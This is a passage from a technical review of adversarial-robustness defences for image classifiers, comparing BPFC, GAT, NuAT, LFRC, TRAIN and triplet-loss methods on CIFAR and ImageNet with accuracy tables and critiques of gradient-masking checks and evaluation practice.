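BPFC reaches almost three-quarters of the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training in about a quarter of the time (1.9 hours instead of 7.2 for 100 epochs). This trade-off looks less favourable when BPFC is compared with the regularised single-step method, an earlier method from the same laboratory that uses single-step attacks and penalises the difference between the logits of two attacked copies. That method takes 1.8 times as long as BPFC but is 11.4 percentage points more accurate under attack.

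A heavier penalty doesn't close the gap. When Addepalli and colleagues multiplied λ by 15 instead of 9 every 25 epochs, accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 34.7% to 40.6%, while clean accuracy fell to 75.3%. When they increased λ even faster, robust accuracy levelled off at about 40% and clean accuracy at about 70%.

### Other datasets and other attacks

BPFC also trails standard adversarial training on the other datasets:

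| Dataset | Attack | BPFC, clean | Adversarial, clean | BPFC, attacked | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, 1,000 steps | 99.1% | 99.3% | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, 1,000 steps | 87.2% | 87.5% | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet | PGD, 20 steps, random target | 40.82% | 47.91% | 32.91% | 43.43% |
| ImageNet | PGD, 100 steps, no target | 40.82% | 47.91% | 12.82% | 19.06% |

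The time saving is much larger on the two small datasets, where an epoch of standard adversarial training took 14 to 17 times as long as one of BPFC. On ImageNet, Addepalli and colleagues used a 50-layer network and expect that tuning the settings would improve the results.

The main paper gives only the targeted ImageNet result, and the untargeted one is in the supplement. The targeted attack is much easier to withstand because it must push each image into one randomly chosen class out of a thousand. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where BPFC keeps 63.1% accuracy against randomly targeted attacks and 34.4% against untargeted ones.

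On CIFAR-10, BPFC does better than adversarial training against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation in Euclidean distance. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack needed an average distance of 0.804 to fool the BPFC network and 0.697 to fool the adversarially trained one. The linear model of BPFC predicts this advantage, since the penalty limits the l2 norm of the weights, which a Euclidean attack exploits. But the distances were about equal on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST adversarial training did better, at 2.142 against 1.789.

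BPFC's advantage seemed far larger under DeepFool, another Euclidean attack, with an average distance of 2.755 against 1.098. This probably reflects DeepFool's weakness more than BPFC's robustness, because Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the same network on every image with perturbations less than a third as large.

### How much do the bit planes matter?

Addepalli and colleagues also trained versions that compare each image with a different kind of copy. In the table, the typical change is the root mean square change in a colour value, assuming values are evenly spread.

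| Copy | Typical change | Clean | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 3 bits after adding noise (BPFC) | 10.3 | 82.4% | 34.4% |
| Rounded to 3 bits without noise | 9.2 | 82.6% | 30.1% |
| Uniform noise between −8 and 8, no rounding | 4.6 | 82.6% | 31.9% |

Using plain noise instead of bit planes lowers robust accuracy by only 2.5 points. Plain noise also gives higher robust accuracy than rounding without noise, although its changes are half as large. The version with the most correlated errors did worst, which is evidence against the argument that rounding is the better test because its errors are correlated between neighbouring pixels. One likely reason is that rounding without noise always turns a given colour value into the same coarse value, so the network can learn to match those particular copies.

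Most of BPFC's robustness therefore seems to come from heavily penalising any difference between the network's outputs for an image and for a freshly randomised copy. The remaining 2.5 points may come from the bit planes or from the size of BPFC's changes, which are more than twice as large as those made by the plain noise. Uniform noise between about −18 and 18 would match BPFC's typical change and make a fairer comparison, but Addepalli and colleagues do not report results for it.

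There is some evidence that the size of BPFC's changes to the image matters. For very small changes, its penalty is close to a penalty on the Jacobian. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with a direct Jacobian penalty at three weights. The lightest gave 77.5% clean accuracy and 4.5% under PGD, and the heaviest gave 63.5% and 13.0%. Both PGD accuracies are far below BPFC's. Other differences in training explain part of this, since standard adversarial training reached only 29.5% under PGD in the same experiments. But a Jacobian penalty constrains the network only very close to each image, whereas BPFC's altered copies lie as far away as an attack can reach, or farther.

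### Checks for gradient masking

BPFC avoids two common causes of gradient masking, preprocessing and a training attack that the network can learn to defeat, but the loss surface could still be too uneven for PGD to search reliably. Addepalli and colleagues checked for this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images by restarting the attack from many random points within the perturbation budget and counting an image as robust only if every run failed. Accuracy under 50-step PGD fell from 35.6% with one start to 35.1% with 100 starts and 34.9% with 1,000, a difference of seven images between one start and 1,000.

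Adding steps also made little difference, with accuracy on the full test set at 34.68% after 50 steps and 34.44% after 1,000. Restarts mattered more on MNIST, where they lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 79.9% for BPFC and from 92.9% to 90.6% for standard adversarial training. The MNIST figure of 85.7% is therefore several points too high.

The restart check also cast doubt on a variant that had looked better than BPFC. The variant replaces the squared distance between the logits with the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences. It had 92.1% clean accuracy, about as high as ordinary training, and 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about as high as adversarial training. Under 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 35.9%. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts of a 500-step attack cut accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%. Addepalli and colleagues concluded that the variant was masking its gradients.

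A possible explanation is that the l1 norm penalises sudden jumps less heavily than a squared penalty does. A squared penalty counts one difference of 10 the same as a hundred differences of 1, while the l1 norm counts it the same as ten. The network can then reduce the penalty by agreeing closely with most copies and disagreeing sharply with a few, which would leave the loss surface uneven. Accuracy that falls this far under restarts would probably fall further under a better attack. If 24.8% were the true figure, the variant would be respectable, since TRADES gave similar results at its lightest weight.

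The gradient-free tests are less informative. SPSA estimates the gradient from how the outputs change when the image is shifted in random directions. Under this attack, the BPFC network kept 70.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 70.8%. Gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy much more, as they should when gradients are not masked. But SPSA was too weak to reveal much, since the two networks scored almost the same under it despite differing by 12.6 points under PGD. Addepalli and colleagues ran it for only five iterations. They also confirmed that every image that withstood PGD with 100 restarts also withstood 100,000 random perturbations, which is an even weaker attack.

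For their adaptive attacks, Addepalli and colleagues put BPFC's own penalty into the loss that the attacker maximises:

$$\lambda_{ce}\,L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda_g\,\|g(x')-g(q(x'))\|_2^2-\lambda_{LSB}\,\|x'-q(x')\|_2^2 .$$

The last term favours attacked images close to their own coarse copies, where the penalty might have had little effect, but it made the attack weaker. None of the combinations did noticeably better than ordinary PGD. The lowest accuracy after 50 steps was 34.41%, against 34.68% for PGD, and it came from maximising the BPFC penalty alone, without using the label. Disagreement with the coarse copy is therefore a good guide to where the network fails.

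One of the results looks like an error. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant should not change the attack. But with the penalty alone, accuracy was 34.4% at a coefficient of 0.5, 59.2% at 1 and 35.3% at 10. On the other two datasets, the coefficient made almost no difference, as expected.

### The missing AutoAttack result

The PGD attacks in these tests, including the adaptive ones, all use the cross-entropy loss, BPFC's penalty or both. An untargeted attack on the cross-entropy can get locked into moving towards one wrong class early on and miss a closer boundary with another. Targeting each wrong class in turn avoids this, but Addepalli and colleagues targeted only a random class or the least likely one, which are rarely the easiest to reach.

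AutoAttack covers this gap with its targeted attacks. Croce and Hein released it in March 2020, about a month before the BPFC preprint, so its absence from that paper is understandable. There appears to be no later AutoAttack result for BPFC, from its designers or anyone else. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, had 99 CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026, none of them for BPFC. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) write in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* that BPFC and similar methods weaken under stronger attacks, but they did not test BPFC, and the paper they cite is from 2017, three years before BPFC existed.

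The laboratory that developed BPFC had what it needed to test the method with AutoAttack. Later in 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues published AutoAttack results in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* for what appear to be the baseline networks from the BPFC paper, since the clean and PGD accuracies match. Accuracy fell from 46.96% under 500-step PGD to 44.57% under AutoAttack for standard adversarial training, and from 45.79% to 43.72% for the regularised single-step method. The paper cited BPFC but left it out of the comparison.

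If BPFC lost about as much as these two networks, it would keep around 32% under AutoAttack. This is a guess, and some defences lose far more. Gomes found that Feature Scatter passed several standard checks for gradient masking: PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced its accuracy to 0%, iterative attacks beat FGSM, and SPSA reduced accuracy about as much as PGD. Yet its accuracy fell from 67.5% under PGD to 39.0% under AutoAttack. Gomes used only 25 PGD steps, and BPFC has at least withstood a much longer attack with many restarts. The lack of an AutoAttack result for BPFC still matters, because JARN, another method trained without adversarial examples, has an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.26% on RobustBench.

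### The return to adversarial examples

In the same paper, Sriramanan and colleagues went back to training on attacks, but with only one attack step per image. Single-step training alone can leave a network vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Their network trained on plain FGSM examples classified 96.9% of images correctly under FGSM, more than its 92.9% on clean images, but 0% under PGD. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting, and *SORA* describes it as sudden because robustness to multi-step attacks can vanish within a few epochs.

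Guided adversarial training (GAT) counters it with a consistency penalty. To the cross-entropy loss it adds

$$\lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $p$ gives the predicted probabilities and $x'$ is the attacked image. The same term helps to create the attack, which maximises it along with the cross-entropy. GAT starts each attack from random noise of a fixed size and drops the extra term from the attack in alternate iterations, so the network faces more varied attacks.

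GAT's penalty resembles BPFC's, but it compares probabilities instead of logits and uses an attacked copy of the image instead of a coarse one. On ResNet-18, GAT's accuracy was 80.5% on clean images, 53.1% under 500-step PGD and 47.30% under AutoAttack. This was nearly 19 points higher than BPFC under PGD and about 2 points lower on clean images. The two methods also differ in other settings, but the simplest explanation for such a large gain is that even a crude attack finds directions that random changes to the image almost never find.

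A year later, the group changed the way it measured the disagreement. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, argued that GAT's penalty restricts the outputs equally in all directions, which smooths the network more than necessary. Their nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT) puts the logit differences for a batch into a matrix $D$, with one row per image and one column per class, and minimises

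$$L(\theta,X,Y)+\lambda\,\|D\|_* ,\qquad D=g(X')-g(X).$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy summed over the clean batch $X$ with labels $Y$, $X'$ is the attacked batch, and the nuclear norm $\|D\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $D$. BPFC's penalty for a batch is the sum of the squared entries of a similar matrix. A case with two images and two classes shows the difference:

$$D_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

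The squared entries of $D_1$ and $D_2$ both add up to 2, but the nuclear norm is 1.41 for $D_1$, where both images shift in the same direction, and 2 for $D_2$, where they shift in different directions. NuAT therefore penalises shifts in different directions more than shifts in the same direction. Its attack maximises the same norm, so it spreads images over more of the wrong classes.

The 2021 paper compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

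| Training | Attack steps in training | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1 | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| NuAT | 1 | 81.01% | 52.97% | 49.24% |
| NuAT with weight averaging | 1 | 82.21% | 53.95% | 50.75% |
| Standard adversarial | 10 | 81.12% | 52.89% | 48.75% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.47% | 52.61% | 49.06% |

Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights instead of the final ones. TRADES gained only 0.3 points from it under AutoAttack, and NuAT gained 1.5.

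The standard adversarially trained network in this table reaches 52.9% under PGD, compared with 47.0% for the one in the BPFC paper. BPFC is about 18 points behind this stronger network, rather than the 12.6 points it was behind the weaker one. GAT looked better than standard adversarial training in 2020, but the stronger network almost equals GAT under PGD and beats it under AutoAttack.

Sriramanan and colleagues found single-step NuAT less stable than a two-step version for large networks and long training runs, so they built a hybrid that switches to two steps when the loss on clean training images suddenly drops. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports that adding either GAT's or NuAT's penalty to its single-step method, which starts from stronger noise, caused no catastrophic overfitting and usually improved the results. *SORA* later found that many fast methods that work on standard benchmarks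 lose robustness on medical images. Some needed retuning, and for others it found no setting that worked.

BPFC avoids this failure because it never trains on an attack, and its robustness under PGD appears to be real. Its main selling point was speed, but it saves a lot of time only compared with multi-step training. Compared with the regularised single-step method, BPFC takes 58 fewer seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy is a quarter lower.

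## How does latent feature relation consistency work, and how much does it add?

Unlike BPFC, latent feature relation consistency (LFRC) uses a multi-step attack during training. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual adversarial training for the gap between the clean and attacked similarity matrices. They expected a network whose features scatter less under attack to make fewer mistakes.

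### From feature maps to a penalty

Each training step begins with a 10-step PGD attack on a batch of 128 images. The network then processes the clean batch $X$ and the attacked batch $X'$ side by side. In ResNet-18, the last group of layers, or block, produces 512 feature maps per image. LFRC averages each map over its height $H$ and width $W$, which gives image $b$ one number for each map $c$:

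$$A_{b,c}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} f_{b,c,h,w}.$$

It then divides each image's vector by its length. With the results as the rows of $Q$ for the clean batch and $Q'$ for the attacked one, the similarity matrices are

$$M=QQ^\top,\qquad M'=Q'Q'^\top .$$

Each matrix has 16,384 entries. The 128 on the diagonal always equal 1, and the rest come in matching pairs, which leaves 8,128 distinct similarities per batch. Averaging each map makes the similarities quick to compute but discards position, so a map with activity in the top left corner gives the same number as one with equal activity in the bottom right.

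The penalty is the average exponential of the absolute differences:

$$L_{\mathrm{LFRC}}=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}|}.$$

Because $e^0=1$, its lowest possible value is 1. In the earlier example with two cats and a dog, the attack changed the cat–cat similarity by 0.08 and the two cat–dog similarities by 0.82 and 0.81, so the penalty is

$$\frac{3+2\,(e^{0.08}+e^{0.82}+e^{0.81})}{9}\approx1.58 .$$

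The exponential penalises large differences more steeply than small ones. Its slope is 1.08 for the cat–cat pair and about 2.3 for each cat–dog pair, and the ratio between the slopes can't grow much beyond this. A ResNet block ends by setting negative values to zero, so the cosines lie between 0 and 1, no difference exceeds 1, and the slope stays between 1 and 2.72.

With standard adversarial training, the total loss is

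$$L(\theta,X',Y)+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{LFRC}},\qquad \lambda=100 .$$

The formula of Liu and colleagues allows a penalty at several layers at once, but by default they apply it only after the last block. A weight of 100 is heavy, even though the penalty averages over many pairs. If one image's similarity to each of the other 127 is off by just 0.01, this adds as much to the total loss as raising that image's own cross-entropy by 2. An image has a cross-entropy of 2 when the model gives its true class a probability of 14%.

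LFRC adds little computation. A 10-step attack and the weight update take about eleven passes forward and back through the network, and the clean batch adds one more. TRADES and ALP already process the clean batch, so adding LFRC to them requires little more than computing its matrices.

### Relational distillation

Comparing similarity matrices was an established technique in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a trained "teacher". *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats it as a third kind of imitation, alongside copying the teacher's logits and copying its features.

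*Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (Tung and Mori, 2019) used a loss very close to LFRC's, although Liu and colleagues do not cite it. The loss is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the student's similarity matrices for a batch. It keeps every position in the feature maps and normalises the rows of each matrix, whereas LFRC normalises the feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the student's error by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points compared with training on labels alone.

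Other methods compare different relations. *Delving Deep into Semantic Relation Distillation* (2025) describes one that matches distances between pairs of examples and angles formed by triplets. *Adversarial Contrastive Distillation with Adaptive Denoising* (2023) uses a robust teacher and matches relations among its predictions, with one loss for clean images and another for attacked ones.

LFRC uses a single network's response to the clean batch as the teacher and its response to the attacked batch as the student. This removes the need for a second network, but it also means the teacher's features change throughout training.

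### What the loss cannot detect

Tung and Mori point out that rotating the teacher's whole feature space leaves their loss unchanged. They count this as an advantage, since a student can then arrange its features in its own way. The same property is a weakness in a defence. If $R$ is any rotation or reflection, then

$$(QR)(QR)^\top=QRR^\top Q^\top=QQ^\top ,$$

so an attack that turned every feature vector in the batch by the same amount would leave LFRC's penalty at its minimum.

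Real features after a ResNet block can't be negative, so they can't rotate freely, but they can still be swapped. If an attack swapped the activity of the feature maps that respond to cats with that of the maps that respond to dogs, every value would stay non-negative and every cosine would stay the same. The reflection in the toy example was such a swap. The network got all three images wrong, but the penalty would be exactly 1. The targeted attacks of Su and colleagues, which moved each class onto the next, came close to this.

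The cross-entropy term has to rule this out. It requires the final layer to label attacked cats "cat", which ties their features to a particular region. However, standard adversarial training applies this term only to attacked images, so the relation penalty is the only direct constraint on the features of clean images. TRADES and ALP also apply a label loss to clean images, which ties their features to a region as well.

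### Which of the two matrices moves?

Liu and colleagues want the attacked relations to become as good as the clean ones. The penalty itself is symmetric, though, and pulls the two matrices towards each other with equal force:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LFRC}}}{\partial M'_{ij}}=-\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LFRC}}}{\partial M_{ij}} .$$

Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the clean features worse. If the clean dog in the example moves from 90 degrees to 45, the penalty drops from 1.58 to 1.08 without any change in the attacked images. But the clean dog has crossed the boundary at 47.5 degrees, so the network labels it a cat.

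A common remedy is to treat the clean matrix as a constant when computing gradients, so that the penalty acts only through the attacked features. Liu and colleagues do not include this step in their equations or training algorithm. Their algorithm updates the weights with the gradient of the total loss, which, read literally, passes through both batches. They report no comparison between the two versions, although it would take only one more training run. Tung and Mori did not face this choice in their experiments because the teacher's weights are fixed.

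### Results under AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues added LFRC to three kinds of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with the usual budget of 8, for the best saved version of each network:

| Dataset | Training | ResNet-18, without LFRC | ResNet-18, with LFRC | WideResNet, without LFRC | WideResNet, with LFRC |
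|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 46.77% | 47.55% | 48.87% | 49.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.30% | 49.39% | 51.60% | 51.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP | 47.42% | 48.18% | 48.17% | 48.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 22.39% | 23.65% | 24.24% | 24.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 23.10% | 24.55% | 26.78% | 27.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALP | 21.10% | 22.84% | 23.83% | 24.11% |

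LFRC raises accuracy in all twelve comparisons. The average gain is 1.2 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 0.5 points for the larger WideResNet. With TRADES on WideResNet, the CIFAR-10 gain is 0.15 points, equivalent to 15 more of the 10,000 test images classified correctly.

LFRC's measured gain is sometimes larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. For standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, LFRC adds 2.43 points under 20-step PGD but 1.26 under AutoAttack. For TRADES, the gains are slightly larger under AutoAttack on both datasets.

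LFRC only slightly reduces robust overfitting. In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack falls by 2.7 percentage points between the best checkpoint and the end of training, and adding LFRC reduces that drop to 2.2 points. The consistency method of Tack and colleagues, which also used more varied image augmentations, almost eliminated the drop.

The effect on clean accuracy depends on the method that LFRC joins. This table gives the change in percentage points:

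| Dataset | Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | +0.57 | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | +1.83 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALP | +0.58 | +0.30 |

Adding the penalty lowers clean accuracy in every case for standard adversarial training, but raises it in three of four cases for TRADES. We would expect this if the penalty degrades clean features when no label loss constrains them. That explanation fits the form of the loss, but twelve single runs can't establish it.

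### Where to apply the penalty, and how to measure the difference

Liu and colleagues tried the penalty after each of ResNet-18's four blocks, and they also replaced the exponential with the absolute or the squared difference. All these networks used standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Version | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No LFRC | 49.99% | 46.77% |
| After block 1 | 49.40% | 45.91% |
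| After block 2 | 50.24% | 46.52% |
| After block 3 | 50.71% | 46.36% |
| After block 4 (default) | 50.99% | 47.55% |
| After block 4, absolute difference | 50.25% | 46.63% |
| After block 4, squared difference | 50.43% | 47.01% |

The penalty seems to help against PGD when applied after any block except the first, but it helps against AutoAttack only when applied after the last. Liu and colleagues suggest that matching relations in an early layer does not guarantee that they still match in later layers.

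The early layers also need less correction. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) found that after adversarial training, clean and attacked features are similar in the early layers and diverge in the final one, which agrees with the measurements of Cianfarani and colleagues. Tung and Mori likewise gained nothing by adding earlier blocks to their distillation loss. They suggest that early layers encode generic features found in many images, so similarities between these features carry less information about class.

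The comparison between measures is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues used a weight of 100 in every experiment, and the same weight affects the three versions very differently. When a similarity is off by 0.1, the exponential has a slope of 1.11 and the squared difference has a slope of 0.2. The squared version was therefore a much weaker penalty, and a higher weight might have improved it.

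The absolute difference scored slightly below adversarial training alone, which is puzzling for a different reason. Its slope is always 1, so at a weight of 100 its gradient for each pair matches the exponential's at some weight between 37 and 100. Liu and colleagues tried weights up to 200 for the exponential, and every setting beat adversarial training alone. The exponential's extra pressure on the largest differences may matter a great deal. A simpler explanation is that accuracy varies between training runs by nearly as much as LFRC adds.

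### How much is a gain of one point worth?

Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights will differ a little in accuracy. Liu and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no measure of this spread, but other papers provide estimates. Tack and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.28 points in accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of standard adversarial training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a spread of 0.18 points in robust accuracy over five runs.

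If two single runs each have a standard deviation of 0.28, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.40. LFRC's gain of 0.78 points over standard adversarial training is about twice that, so it is probably not just luck, though another pair of runs could easily give half or twice the gain. For WideResNet-28-10, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained ten networks with TRADES and reported 54.44% with a spread of 0.39, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 for the difference between two runs. The 0.15-point gain on that architecture is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

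All twelve comparisons favour LFRC, which is better evidence than any single gain. If LFRC had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. Liu and colleagues tried different layers, measures and weights in only one of the twelve settings, so tuning explains little of the pattern in the other eleven. LFRC most likely has a small real effect, at least for ResNet-18.

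They also chose the best saved version of each network by its accuracy under PGD on the CIFAR-10 test set, which lets information about the test images leak into the result. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that a version chosen using 1,000 held-out training images had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set. The bias is small, and here it benefits the networks without LFRC too.

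Training settings are a larger concern. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings used in dozens of papers and found them highly inconsistent. Two slightly different sets of choices, both common in the literature, changed robust accuracy by about 5 points. Most of the difference came from weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. These are their results for standard adversarial training of a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

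| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing the weight decay barely affects clean accuracy, so someone who tuned the network on clean images would not notice the effect on robustness. Liu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002. With 0.0005 and no additional penalty, Pang and colleagues report 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18, about a point more than the 47.55% that standard adversarial training reached with LFRC. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one, added another 0.73 points. This is almost exactly LFRC's gain, and label smoothing requires no extra pass through the network.

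Liu and colleagues used the same settings with and without LFRC, so their comparison is fair, but it shows only that LFRC improves a weakly tuned network. Some of the gain might disappear in a well-tuned network, where weight decay has already removed some of the same errors. As a precedent, Rice and colleagues matched nearly all the then-recent improvements on adversarial training just by saving the best version of the network trained with the original method. Its robust error was 42.3%, lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES.

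One experiment does test LFRC on top of a stronger method. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), introduced in 2020, shifts the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss before computing each update, so that training favours weights whose neighbours also work well. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues obtained these results:

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
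| Standard adversarial | 49.99% | 46.77% |
| With LFRC | 50.99% | 47.55% |
| With AWP | 54.02% | 49.12% |
| With both | 54.35% | 50.18% |

AWP alone adds three times as much as LFRC under AutoAttack. Adding LFRC to AWP gains another 1.06 points, so the two methods do not seem to correct the same errors. This is the best sign that LFRC could still help a well-trained network, but the result again comes from a single run, and the additional gain under PGD is only 0.33 points.

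### Could the gains come from masked gradients?

Like a BPFC network, a network trained with LFRC has no filter or detector for an attacker to work around. The black-box attacks were also less effective than the white-box attack, as expected. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with standard adversarial training and LFRC had 61.62% accuracy on PGD examples transferred from another adversarially trained network, 54.55% under Square Attack and 50.99% under white-box PGD. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely.

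Liu and colleagues did not try an attack aimed at the relations themselves. Such an attack could make an image less similar to clean images of its own class and more similar to those of another, then start from that altered image to change the label. *LAFEAT* uses latent features to attack defended networks, and argues that attacks which treat the network as a whole may misjudge its robustness.

The same gap exists in training, where the attack only raises the cross-entropy, whereas the attack in TRADES searches for the largest disagreement. Searching for the largest disagreement in relations would be more complicated because each similarity depends on two images, so the attack would have to perturb the whole batch together.

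In the appendix, Liu and colleagues combine LFRC with standard training instead of adversarial training. They report 50.12% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than adversarial training achieved. This is the result that most needs a stronger test. If the label loss here covers only clean images, as it does in standard training, then matching relations provides almost all of the robustness by itself, which would be the paper's most striking finding. But the released ALP model also combined a consistency penalty with a label loss on clean images only, and it failed. Liu and colleagues report neither AutoAttack accuracy nor clean accuracy for this network, so the result can't yet count as evidence that matching relations is enough.

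### Later work on relations

There appears to be no independent replication of LFRC, but several other methods use relations among features or images. *Inter-feature Relationship Certifies Robust Generalization of Adversarial Training* generates adversarial training examples that raise the loss while preserving the inter-feature relationship of natural data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) uses no attacks in training and pushes the similarities between a network's features towards those computed from the pixels. It reports gains against black-box attacks, which are a much weaker test than AutoAttack.

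The method most similar to LFRC takes its clean relations from a separate network. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* that adversarial training damages the arrangement of clean images in feature space by pulling them towards their attacked copies. As evidence, they trained networks with TRADES at weights β from 1 to 6 and classified test images by a vote among their nearest neighbours in feature space. The vote became less accurate as β increased.

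The TRAIN method trains two networks at once. An ordinary ResNet-18 learns from clean images alone, and a larger network learns by adversarial training. A penalty pushes the relations among attacked images in the larger network to resemble the relations among clean images in the ordinary one. The penalty updates only the larger network, so it can't make the ordinary network's features worse to match the attacked ones.

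Mi and colleagues convert the cosine similarities into the probability that one image is a neighbour of another, after subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbour. They don't match the cosines directly because the two networks arrange their features too differently. For the first cat in the toy example, the clean probabilities are about 66% for the other cat and 34% for the dog. After the attack, they are 51% and 49%. The penalty compares these probabilities, so it depends on which images are relatively close, not on the exact angles.

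On CIFAR-100, they compared TRAIN with a version that matches the cosines directly and with one that lets adversarial training alter the reference network:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 60.44% | 24.81% |
| Matching cosines directly | 64.00% | 24.92% |
| TRAIN, altered reference | 62.10% | 25.78% |
| TRAIN | 66.39% | 25.81% |

TRAIN's gain of 1.00 point under AutoAttack is similar to LFRC's, but TRAIN also raises clean accuracy by almost 6 points, whereas LFRC lowered it for standard adversarial training. TRAIN adds 28 seconds to an 821-second training epoch. Mi and colleagues trained all their networks with one random seed, so the small differences under AutoAttack are as uncertain as those for LFRC.

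Matching cosines directly, the version most like LFRC, added only 0.11 points under AutoAttack. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because their two matrices come from the same network and are easier to match. A more relevant result for LFRC is that letting adversarial training change the clean features lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points without improving robustness. If LFRC's gradients pass through the clean batch, holding the clean matrix constant might recover some of the accuracy that standard adversarial training loses when LFRC is added.

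## What else can adversarial features be matched to?

LFRC and TRAIN match attacked images to clean ones by how each relates to the rest of the batch. Other defences pull an attacked image's features towards clean images of the same class, the neurons that matter for that class, an easier version of the same image, or the features of a separate generative model.

### Images of the same class

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, started from the observation that an attack moves an image's features towards the wrong class. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, misclassified attacked images lay only 1.05 times as far from the wrong class's clean images as those images lay from one another. Their remedy borrows the triplet loss from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together. Each triplet contains an attacked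 image $x'$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class:

$$\max\big(0,\;D(x',x_p)-D(x',x_n)+\alpha\big).$$

Here $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity at the last hidden layer, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Training adds this term to the cross-entropy on attacked images, along with a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

In the earlier example with two cats and a dog, the attack moved one cat to 50 degrees. The other cat's clean features are at 0 degrees and the dog's are at 90, so the attacked cat is at a distance of 0.36 from the other cat and 0.23 from the dog. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.22. The cat that the attack moved only to 25 degrees is closer to its own class than to the dog by more than the margin, so its loss is zero.

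Most images of other classes are too far away to produce any loss, so Mao and colleagues choose the nearest one in a small batch as $x_n$. Under 20-step PGD with 20 random restarts, their CIFAR-10 network kept 50.03% accuracy, compared with 45.21% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 86.21% compared with 87.14%. When they chose $x_n$ at random, accuracy was 49.94% with one random start but only 45.55% with 20, so almost all of the gain disappeared. On Tiny ImageNet, the method gained only 1.2 points under the same kind of attack and lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy.

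These tests predate AutoAttack. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019), posted four months earlier, also added a triplet loss to adversarial training, but it measured distances at the network's final layer.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, compare each attacked image with a whole batch of clean ones. Let $z$ be a feature vector after a small extra network and scaling to length 1, $P$ the clean images in the batch that share the attacked image's class, and $A$ all the clean images. The loss for one attacked image is

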